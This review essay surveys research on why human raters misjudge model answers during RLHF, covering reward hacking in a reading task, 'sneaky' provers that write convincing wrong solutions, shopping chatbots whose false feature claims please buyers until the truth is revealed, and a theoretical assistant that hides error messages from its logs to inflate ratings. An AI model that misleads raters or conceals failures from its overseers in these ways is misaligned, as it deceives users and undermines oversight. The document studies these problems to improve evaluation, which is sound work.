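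The most serious problems concern the reading task. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length and far below the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 can handle. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. This is a model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it could evidently follow them.

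The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without access to the story, they could not penalise invented quotations. The language model, for its part, usually lacked the information to choose the correct answer. As a result, making arguments more persuasive was almost the only way to increase the reward.

The starting model also answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers had not noticed. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models chose a single letter about 98% of the time. A model that always answers "B" will be right on about half of a balanced set of two-option questions, and the original reading model's accuracy was close to that, at roughly 52% before training and 50% after.

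Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern in the Chatbot Arena setup. The reward model's score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, which they call reward hacking. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose during training, from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

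They also tried the new model and prompts with the text still missing, as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story was crucial to the improvement. But the reward hacking was also absent, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it, since changing the model and prompts was enough to remove it. They did not test those two changes separately. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, and their academic budget was limited.

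An older result also suggests that the model could do more than persuade. Correctness in the reading task rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the remaining text or the wording of the options must have contained some useful clues.

The new experiments did not include human raters, so the repaired model's false positive rate is unknown. The model is 72% accurate, and the 28% of its answers that are wrong could be more convincing than the starting model's errors, less convincing or about the same. Accuracy and the false positive rate are separate terms in the formula for approval, and one can improve while the other gets worse. The rate also can't be inferred from the absence of reward hacking, because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same.

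A repeat with human raters would need more questions than the original. If the starting model is wrong on 51% of questions and the repaired model on 28%, both will be wrong on at most 28%, and on about 14% if their errors are unrelated. Finding 100 such questions would then take a sample of about 360 to 700.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups. The same objection probably applies to the other reading setup, because its reward model did not see the story either. The flaws in the programming setup were less serious. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, and training capped programs at 384 tokens. The cap may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why raters found the programs hard to read. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws caused most of the programming effect.

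The original researchers replied that flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described the experiment as a model organism, a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long article, and noted that popular training software often truncates text. They conceded that leading laboratories may be able to afford longer inputs, but said that many other companies may not. They maintained that the deception was unintended but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

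The reply's point that real raters miss things and reward models inherit their blind spots is correct, but it is less convincing as a defence of this pipeline. The raters in the study could see the passage, even if they had only three minutes to use it, whereas the reward model had no access to it. Hiding most of the story from the language model doesn't imitate a hurried rater, and a developer who found that most training questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix the problem. The original paper also contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that deliberately induce misleading behaviour, and a model organism with built-in flaws is closer to those experiments.

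The criticisms concern how the answers were produced, so they don't affect the measurements of how people judged them. Raters who had passed a screening test, and who earned more for correct verdicts, approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the models trained on the reading task. This is good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can mislead hurried raters. But the criticisms greatly weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF tends to produce such answers in the reading task. They weaken it less for programming, although the programming setup did not use a reward model.

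Fluri later co-wrote a broader critique of the field, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter et al., 2026), which argues that many studies of this general kind need stronger evidence before they can robustly support critical safety decisions.

### Training models to write answers that people can check

An earlier project at OpenAI tried to reduce raters' mistakes by changing the answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4-family models to solve grade-school maths problems and measured how well human contractors could judge each solution in 45 seconds.

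Training on correctness alone produced a strong solver whose solutions were hard to follow. They grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's solutions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from the researchers' alternative method.

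That method is a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover is either "helpful" and rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, or "sneaky" and rewarded for incorrect ones that it scores highly. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from provers in earlier rounds, and then train the prover against it.

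The theory behind the game sets two conditions, which resemble the two approval rates in the formula above. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it, so its false positive rate is zero. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a suitable equilibrium of the game satisfies both conditions exactly if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models only approximate this, so the researchers look for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's solutions and takes longer to fool.

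Training worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. It became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

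As the rounds progressed, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to check as the starting model's, even though the prover was much more accurate. People took no part in the training, so the gain must have carried over from the small verifier to people.

The sneaky prover's errors became harder for both people and the verifier to spot. Contractors still labelled a fairly high share of its solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Most of these solutions were wrong, so the decline corresponds to a rising false positive rate. This evidence is weak because this part of the human study was a pilot that, according to the researchers, had design flaws.

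Raters became better calibrated in Wen and colleagues' programming task after the model was trained for correctness, but these results show that rewarding right answers does not ensure that raters can recognize them. The difference may arise because a programmer with ten minutes can run a confusing program, whereas a contractor with 45 seconds has to follow the reasoning on the page. The result of Wen and colleagues' reading task is closer to Kirchner and colleagues' finding, because training that rewarded only the final choice left the accompanying arguments unhelpful.

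The helpful prover from prover-verifier training was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. To try to remove the gap, they trained one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier could check. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

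In Kim and Lee's experiment with the older Llama-2-7b-chat, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy on a set of maths problems and the translated solutions reached 56.9%, while their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They suggest part of this gap may have arisen because the original prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either 2024 study with human raters.

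## Showing raters the truth after they have judged

Wen and colleagues' raters never learned which wrong answers had fooled them, so we can't tell how many would have withdrawn their approval. A reveal-and-re-rate study adds this step by telling each rater the truth after a first rating and then asking for a second. People can lower a rating just to please the researcher, so the study may also offer a choice with a cost, such as keeping a purchase or paying a fee to return it. A rater who pays the fee probably doesn't want the product.

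### A shopping experiment

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a version of this procedure to compare two shopping chatbots. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned each to one of 10 scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used the first chatbot and 10 used the second.

Participants saw a list of products without their features and received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature, ask about the price, or decide straight away, and in a second round they could ask whatever they had skipped. The model under test had written the chatbot's replies in advance. Participants then bought a product or left with nothing, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the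 product or return it. The regret rate is the share of buyers who returned their product.

Liang and colleagues also scored each decision for "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

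The first chatbot had learned from feedback given immediately after a conversation. The second had learned from feedback given after a simulated outcome, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the reveal | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the reveal | 2.65 | 3.71 |
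| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet users of the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and most of its buyers wanted to return their purchases. Its first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47). For the second chatbot, people who gave higher ratings tended to have made better purchases (p = 0.0005).

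### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by what a rater has to predict. Immediately after a conversation, a customer who rates the advice is partly guessing how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. The customer's estimate is the foresight value:

foresight value = sum over possible situations of (the rater's probability for the situation × the utility expected in it)

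The hindsight value has the same form but takes its probabilities from elsewhere:

hindsight value = sum over possible situations of (a world model's probability for the situation × the utility expected in it)

A world model here is a model that predicts what is true and what will happen next. Suppose that a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. After hearing a confident false claim that the television has 8K, the customer is 90% sure that it does, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A world model assigns this a probability of 10%, so the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more persuasive lie would raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, because the world model has not read the conversation.

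The chatbot gains nothing by lying, even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation. If the world model wrongly gives the feature a probability of 30%, the feedback is wrong, but the hindsight value is −0.4 whatever the chatbot claims.

Liang and colleagues also ran simulations with an older model, Llama-2-7B. True utility was −0.71 after training on immediate feedback and 0.18 after training on hindsight feedback, for which a much larger model simulated the outcomes. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, utility was still 0.12.

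The hindsight must also extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a comparison between two policies can be off when the rater sees only the first N steps of the consequences:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (range of possible rewards per step) / (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number below 1, measures how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the limit is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50. One fact is enough to check a claim about a television's resolution, but judging career advice might require seeing years of consequences, and the researchers accept that a simple simulation may fail in such cases.

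### How much the shopping results show

The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that much of the satisfaction with the first chatbot came from false beliefs. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the researchers assigned the requirements. A participant told to find an 8K television had little freedom to decide that a friendly conversation mattered more than the resolution.

Only buyers learned anything new, but the published averages include everyone. Utility is 0 for non-buyers and between −1 and 1 for buyers, so the first chatbot's published mean (−0.16) and standard deviation (0.87) imply that at least about three-quarters of its users bought something. If non-buyers left their ratings unchanged, the average buyer's rating fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

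Some of the drop could come from being asked twice. The non-buyers can't serve as a control group for this, because they chose not to buy and may differ from buyers in other ways. Liang and colleagues also describe the second rating as one of long-term satisfaction, so some participants may have rated the chatbot's service the first time and the purchase the second time.

The averages also show only the net change. A drop of 1.09 could mean that all 100 users lowered their ratings by about a point, or that 36 lowered theirs by three points while the other 64 changed nothing. The latter is probably closer to what happened, because the standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.55, and a uniform drop wouldn't have changed it. The second chatbot's average barely moved, but 23% of its buyers returned their purchases. Some of them probably lowered their ratings, while other buyers, reassured by the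 reveal, raised theirs.

The regret rate is closer to a count of individual reversals, since each return is one person's decision. But the store was simulated, so returning a product cost nothing. A stricter version of the study would give participants real money or goods and charge them for returns.

Measuring regret also misses customers whom the chatbot wrongly talked out of buying. If the chatbot claims that no television has 8K resolution when one does, the customer buys nothing, so they are never shown the truth and have nothing to return. A study that measures only regret could favour a chatbot that is too discouraging. Telling non-buyers which products would have suited them would fix this.

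Buyers can also remain satisfied because the reveal is incomplete. In one of the researchers' failure cases, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot named the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The customer would still be content after learning that it does have adjustable racks, although the purchase scores only 0.81 for utility. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the rater learns about the chosen product but not the alternatives.

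Another limit is that the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, rather than from people. The model played a customer who consulted two stores' chatbots and picked the better service. Liang and colleagues compared the model with people in 10 scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and its choice matched the majority every time. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and comparing the model with the majority doesn't show how many people disagreed.

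The researchers' rating instructions for the simulated customer defined "very dissatisfied" partly as having received misleading or incorrect information. A simulated customer that follows these instructions will lower its rating when it learns it was lied to, whether or not a real customer would mind. So the simulated ratings can't show whether people prefer pleasant falsehoods, and the human ratings are better evidence.

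Those ratings came from only 10 scenarios. Because the replies were written in advance, one badly misleading reply could lower the ratings given by every participant who received it, so the 100 ratings for each chatbot are not fully independent. However, the second chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so one or two bad replies are unlikely to explain the result.

### Bad answers and bad luck

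In the shopping experiment, the chatbot had a table of the products' features when it answered. If it claimed 8K resolution for a television that the table listed as 4K, the reveal exposed a fault in the answer. By contrast, a chatbot might recommend a suitable television and correctly warn that 2% of these sets fail within a year. If the set then fails, the customer may lower the rating because of outcome bias, though the advice was as good as before.

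In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for outcome bias by giving people the odds as well as the result. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking behind them from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

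The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the death gave them no new information about how well he had reasoned. Across all matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many reported remembering an earlier rating and repeating it, so the true effect may be larger.

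Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than the original 0.21 to 0.53, although the two studies used different calculations and different kinds of participants. Among participants who believed that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08). Telling raters to ignore luck is therefore unlikely to be enough.

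Hindsight bias is a separate problem. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely others would have thought it beforehand. A customer whose television has failed may come to think that the failure was predictable and that the chatbot should have given a stronger warning. This bias is also a reason to record the first rating before the reveal, since people can't reliably say afterwards what they would have thought.

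Judging advice by its outcome can be reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result can be evidence about what the decision maker knew. If a customer doesn't know what data a chatbot had, a broken television is some reason to suspect that the chatbot ignored a warning. Researchers can remove this reason by telling raters what information the model had when it answered.

One way to judge whether a reveal tests the answer or luck is to ask whether a competent adviser with the model's information would have answered differently. A lower rating reflects the quality of the answer if the model had the revealed fact, and luck if chance settled the fact later. Facts that already existed but that the model couldn't see are harder to classify. For example, some features in Liang and colleagues' product data are "not specified". A chatbot that says so has done nothing wrong if the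 customer buys the product anyway and finds that it lacks the feature, but a chatbot that claims the feature is present has made that up, even if the claim turns out to be true.

Researchers can also measure outcome bias directly by showing all raters the same answer and the same statement of the odds, then randomly assigning some to learn of a good outcome and others of a bad one. Any difference between the two groups' ratings is outcome bias, because the answer and the information behind it are identical.

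Luck matters less when a developer averages many ratings for training. Suppose raters score the advice to operate at 5 when the patient survives and 2 when he dies. If 92% survive, the average is 4.76. Advice to have a riskier operation, with the same benefits but an 80% survival rate, would average 4.4, so the better advice still scores higher. Averaging works if the outcomes occur at realistic rates and raters respond to them in proportion to their importance. But it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a particular rater reversed a judgment because of the answer or because of luck.

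### Raters who see only part of what the model did

Liang and colleagues present their method as a remedy for poor predictions, but a television's resolution is fixed before the conversation starts. The customer's error concerns a hidden fact more than a future event. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical theory of this problem for raters who see only part of what a model has done. Such a rater forms beliefs about the rest and judges accordingly:

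apparent value = sum over everything that may have happened of (the rater's probability for it, given what they saw × its true value)

In one of their examples, a software assistant has to install two packages. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can hide error messages from it. Suppose a failed attempt at the second package is worth −5 and not attempting it is worth 0. The rater then values a log with a visible error at −5. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so the rater values the log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. Hiding the error raises the assistant's score by 4 points without changing anything on the computer.

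In Lang and colleagues' version, hiding an error also carries its own penalty, so the assistant learns to hide errors only when raters aren't suspicious enough. Showing raters the full log would remove the advantage of hiding them.

Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who assumes this means the assistant did nothing will undervalue the installation. The assistant then learns to produce long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read. Showing the rater the full facts would raise the installation's rating, so a reveal study should look for increases in approval as well as decreases.

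Lang and colleagues prove that training on such ratings leads to at least one of these problems whenever the behaviour that looks best and the behaviour that is best come apart. The argument starts from a simple identity:

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, which widens the gap between them. Raters must therefore overestimate the model more, underestimate it less, or both. The researchers call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the model sacrifices real value to make its work more visible. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons from a rater who chooses according to apparent value, with some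 noise.

The theory also relates to outcome bias. In one of Lang and colleagues' mathematical examples, the model can't control its luck, but training rewards it for hiding bad luck and for revealing good luck, even though revealing it has a downside. Raters will mark down an unlucky result if they see it, so the model benefits from hiding it.

A developer can sometimes correct for all this by working out what raters believe about the parts they can't see. In four small simulated tests, a version of RLHF that used the rater's exact beliefs found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But some information is missing from the ratings altogether. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings can determine only an average value for the two cases. A rater who sees the actual commands can tell the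 cases apart, which no number of naive judgments can do. Full inspection takes a lot of work, and Lang and colleagues mention combining it with easier judgments based on partial information.

### Ratings and regret in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people sometimes learn later that an answer misled them, and a few return to tell the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

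They were looking for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A conversation has the potential for this if, for example, Claude confirms a conspiracy theory, tells a user whether their partner is a bad person, or writes a complete breakup message. It counted as actual disempowerment only if it contained signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

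Actual distortion of people's actions appeared in about 270 of the conversations (0.018%). In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, making comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, but above average when users had come to hold false beliefs.

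This resembles the shopping experiment, in which misleading advice pleased people until they learned the truth. But Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than asking the same people to rate twice. Their signs of disempowerment also often include expressions of regret, so the definition itself partly explains the low ratings in those conversations. They don't know how the same users would have rated a less directive answer. The classifier also adds some error. More than 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can move a conversation between "mild" and "moderate", which is where the ratings analysis set its cutoff.

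Regret is also ambiguous in these conversations because many of the messages led to rejection, blocking or an argument. A user who regrets a message because the recipient reacted badly may be judging an outcome that depended on luck, as the students did when the patient died. A user who complains "it wasn't me" is objecting to the message itself, and could do so even if the reply had been friendly.

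A lack of regret can't stand in for an informed judgment. The users who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings, but most of them still held those beliefs, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Nobody had told them the missing fact, so their approval remained naive however long it lasted.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would steer a chatbot toward the kind of disempowering answers that users had approved of. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The reward model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the pattern in users' ratings.

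A direct field test would ask users to rate an answer when they receive it, tell a random half of them what was wrong with it, and ask everyone to rate it again some weeks later. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone that long. They warn that their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

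## Giving raters more time, the source text or expert knowledge

Researchers can also inform raters without telling them the answer. They can give hurried raters more time, show the source text to raters who lack evidence, or bring in expert knowledge when raters lack skill. These causes of error overlap in practice, since a rater with one minute to check a long story lacks both time and evidence.

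### Time to read

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected answers from hurried and unhurried readers while building *QuALITY*, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Writers composed four-option questions about stories and articles, and earned a bonus for questions that had one clear answer but were hard to answer quickly. Hurried readers could study the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose. Unhurried readers read the whole text and answered all 20 of its questions, which took about 50 to 60 minutes. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 crowdworkers and earned bonuses for accuracy, so skill and motivation probably explain little of the difference between them.

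The hurried readers answered 48.2% of the questions correctly. Individual unhurried readers chose the gold label (the answer that a study treats as correct) 91.2% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated, because the gold label was the majority vote of the unhurried readers and the question's writer, so each reader's own vote counted towards it. As a fairer check, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to three new readers each, and the new readers' majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time.

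The hurried readers' score probably overstates how much they found in the text. If they guessed at random whenever their search failed, they found the answer to only about 31% of the questions, since 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.48. They may also have used clues in the wording. A language model given only the questions and options scored 43.3%, not far below the hurried readers' 48%.

The hard subset consists of the questions that most of their five hurried readers got wrong, which is 49.9% of all questions. With enough time, the new readers' majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others. Haste therefore explains most of the errors on hard questions, but these questions remain somewhat harder even for people who have read everything. A study that uses the hard subset to measure the effect of time should test new hurried readers on it, since some questions are in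 the subset only because several of the original readers guessed wrong.

Hurried readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though they still had only 45 seconds and the question writers were getting feedback on how to make their questions harder. Pang and colleagues think the readers developed better ways to search, though the removal of weak workers may also have contributed. A study that gives raters more time in a later session should therefore include a control group that gets the same practice without the extra time.

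A modest increase in time may not help much. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave readers five minutes for each QuALITY question. Four of them averaged 48.6%, almost the same as Pang and colleagues' readers, who had 45 seconds. The comparison is rough because the people and questions differed, and Bowman and colleagues did not pay extra for correct answers. They also excluded a fifth reader who scored 89%; including that reader would have raised the average to about 57%. Still, the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so five minutes leaves most people searching for clues. Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit would have the same problem, so doubling it would be a weak test of whether haste caused the errors.

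A researcher can separate the effects of haste from those of missing evidence by keeping the time limit and showing raters the relevant part of the text. Bowman and colleagues did something similar by letting readers question a chatbot that had the story. Readers often asked it for quotations, which they could check against the text, and their accuracy rose to 76.8% in the same five minutes. But the chatbot could also suggest an answer, so the improvement didn't come only from better access to the evidence. A short excerpt would avoid this problem but might leave out too much. Unhurried readers judged that about 81% of the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two of context, and 26% at least a third of the text.

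QuALITY measures mistakes rather than preferences because Pang and colleagues dropped questions that lacked a majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. To study preferences, a researcher would have to give both groups pairs of answers that differ in tone as well as accuracy.

### When information brings a standard with it

Extra information can change what raters think they should be judging. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes.

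Two sensible ways to compare the routes are by partial return, which is the points scored along the route, and by regret, which is the points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose route A goes three squares away from the destination and collects a coin, while route B goes three squares towards it. Route A scores −3 + 1 = −2 and route B scores −3, so A has the better partial return. But A leaves the vehicle six squares further from the destination than B. If there is nothing else to collect, A will finish five points behind, so B has the lower regret.

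The researchers randomly assigned participants to see each route's partial return, its regret or neither. After excluding inattentive participants, the groups had 39, 43 and 42 people, respectively. The researchers didn't tell participants to use the numbers. In smaller experiments, with 9 or 10 people per group, they taught participants one of the rules or reworded the question. The table shows how often people chose the route that each rule favours, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

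| Intervention | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the rewording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

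Seeing the number may have corrected a mistake for people who had miscounted the points, but miscounting can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and the groups moved towards rules that sometimes favour opposite routes. If both numbers had only helped people apply a standard they already held, the groups should have moved towards the same rule. So at least one of the numbers must have led some people to adopt a new standard.

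Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended this, because they wanted people's choices to fit the formula that a training algorithm assumes. They argue that their interventions change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. That is plausible in a game whose scoring the researchers had taught, but less clear for people comparing chatbot answers, who have to decide for themselves how much kindness and accuracy matter.

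People may also follow a rule they don't fully accept. In the new-game experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those taught partial return averaged only 4.8, yet their choices moved strongly towards it, while those taught regret averaged 6.6 and their choices didn't move. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and the control group was already following that rule fairly closely. Even so, a change in verdicts is poor evidence that raters endorse the standard behind their new choices.

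Telling raters that the Constitution dates from 1787 corrects a mistaken belief but leaves them free to put kindness first. An accuracy score beside each answer would also expose the error, but it would suggest that the researcher wants them to judge accuracy. Researchers can check for this effect by showing another group a different score, such as how reassuring each answer is. If each group favours whichever quality it sees scored, the scores are influencing the standard raters apply as well as informing them.

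### Helping non-experts and checking them against experts

Missing skill is harder to supply than a missing fact, because an expert also knows which facts matter and how to use them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who evaluate the results only at the end. This is practice for a time when models outperform everyone and no expert can check their work. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

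Sandwiching allows researchers to compare a non-expert's naive judgment, the same person's assisted judgment and an expert's judgment. A simple measure of success is how much of the distance to the expert the help covers:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (expert accuracy − accuracy without help)

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a chatbot, using QuALITY and MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then another 100 without it.

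| | Without help | Model's best score alone | With help | Expert estimate | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 55% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |

People who had the chatbot's help did better than both the chatbot alone and their own unaided attempts. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and found it useful to collect definitions before asking for an answer.

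The share of the gap closed depends on what counts as expert accuracy. For QuALITY, the 93.5% is a majority vote of three unhurried readers, so the participants' combined answers are a fairer comparison. The accuracy of these rose from 50.0% to 86.0%, which closes 83% of the gap. The 90% for MMLU was only an estimate of how well a committee of specialists would do. There, the help raised the accuracy of combined answers from 66.0% to 78.0%, which closes half the gap.

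No experts took part, because both datasets came with answers. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do, although their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted task. More seriously, Bowman and colleagues dropped the strongest participant from each of the two groups of five, because both did better without help than the model did. This preserved the condition that unaided participants do worse than the model, but made it harder to notice cases where help was useless.

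Help did not make people reliable, either. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. When their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims they didn't know enough to check. Help can therefore leave raters confident in wrong answers, and written critiques and debates carry the same risk.

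*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. A non-expert tells a model what to build, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates the result. The non-expert has the better claim to say whether the program is what they wanted, even though the expert can better tell whether it works.

### Why experts and lay raters disagree

Experts may disagree with lay raters because they notice errors that lay raters miss, or because they like different kinds of answers. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that lay raters miss problems. They used GPT-5.6 to reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, sometimes prompting it to act as a friend or a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults looked for several behaviours in the replies, including endorsement, which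 mainly means agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame.

The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 of them (60%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%). When the trained raters agreed that endorsement was absent, the lay majority also said so 86% of the time. Lay raters were more inclined to see soothing where the trained raters didn't. They caught 86% of the instances of soothing that both trained raters had marked, but correctly reported its absence only 59% of the time.

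Because the lay raters had instructions to look for endorsement, these misses look more like a lack of skill than a difference in taste. But the trained raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing. The 30 instances are the ones these raters agreed on, so the instances are probably clearer than average.

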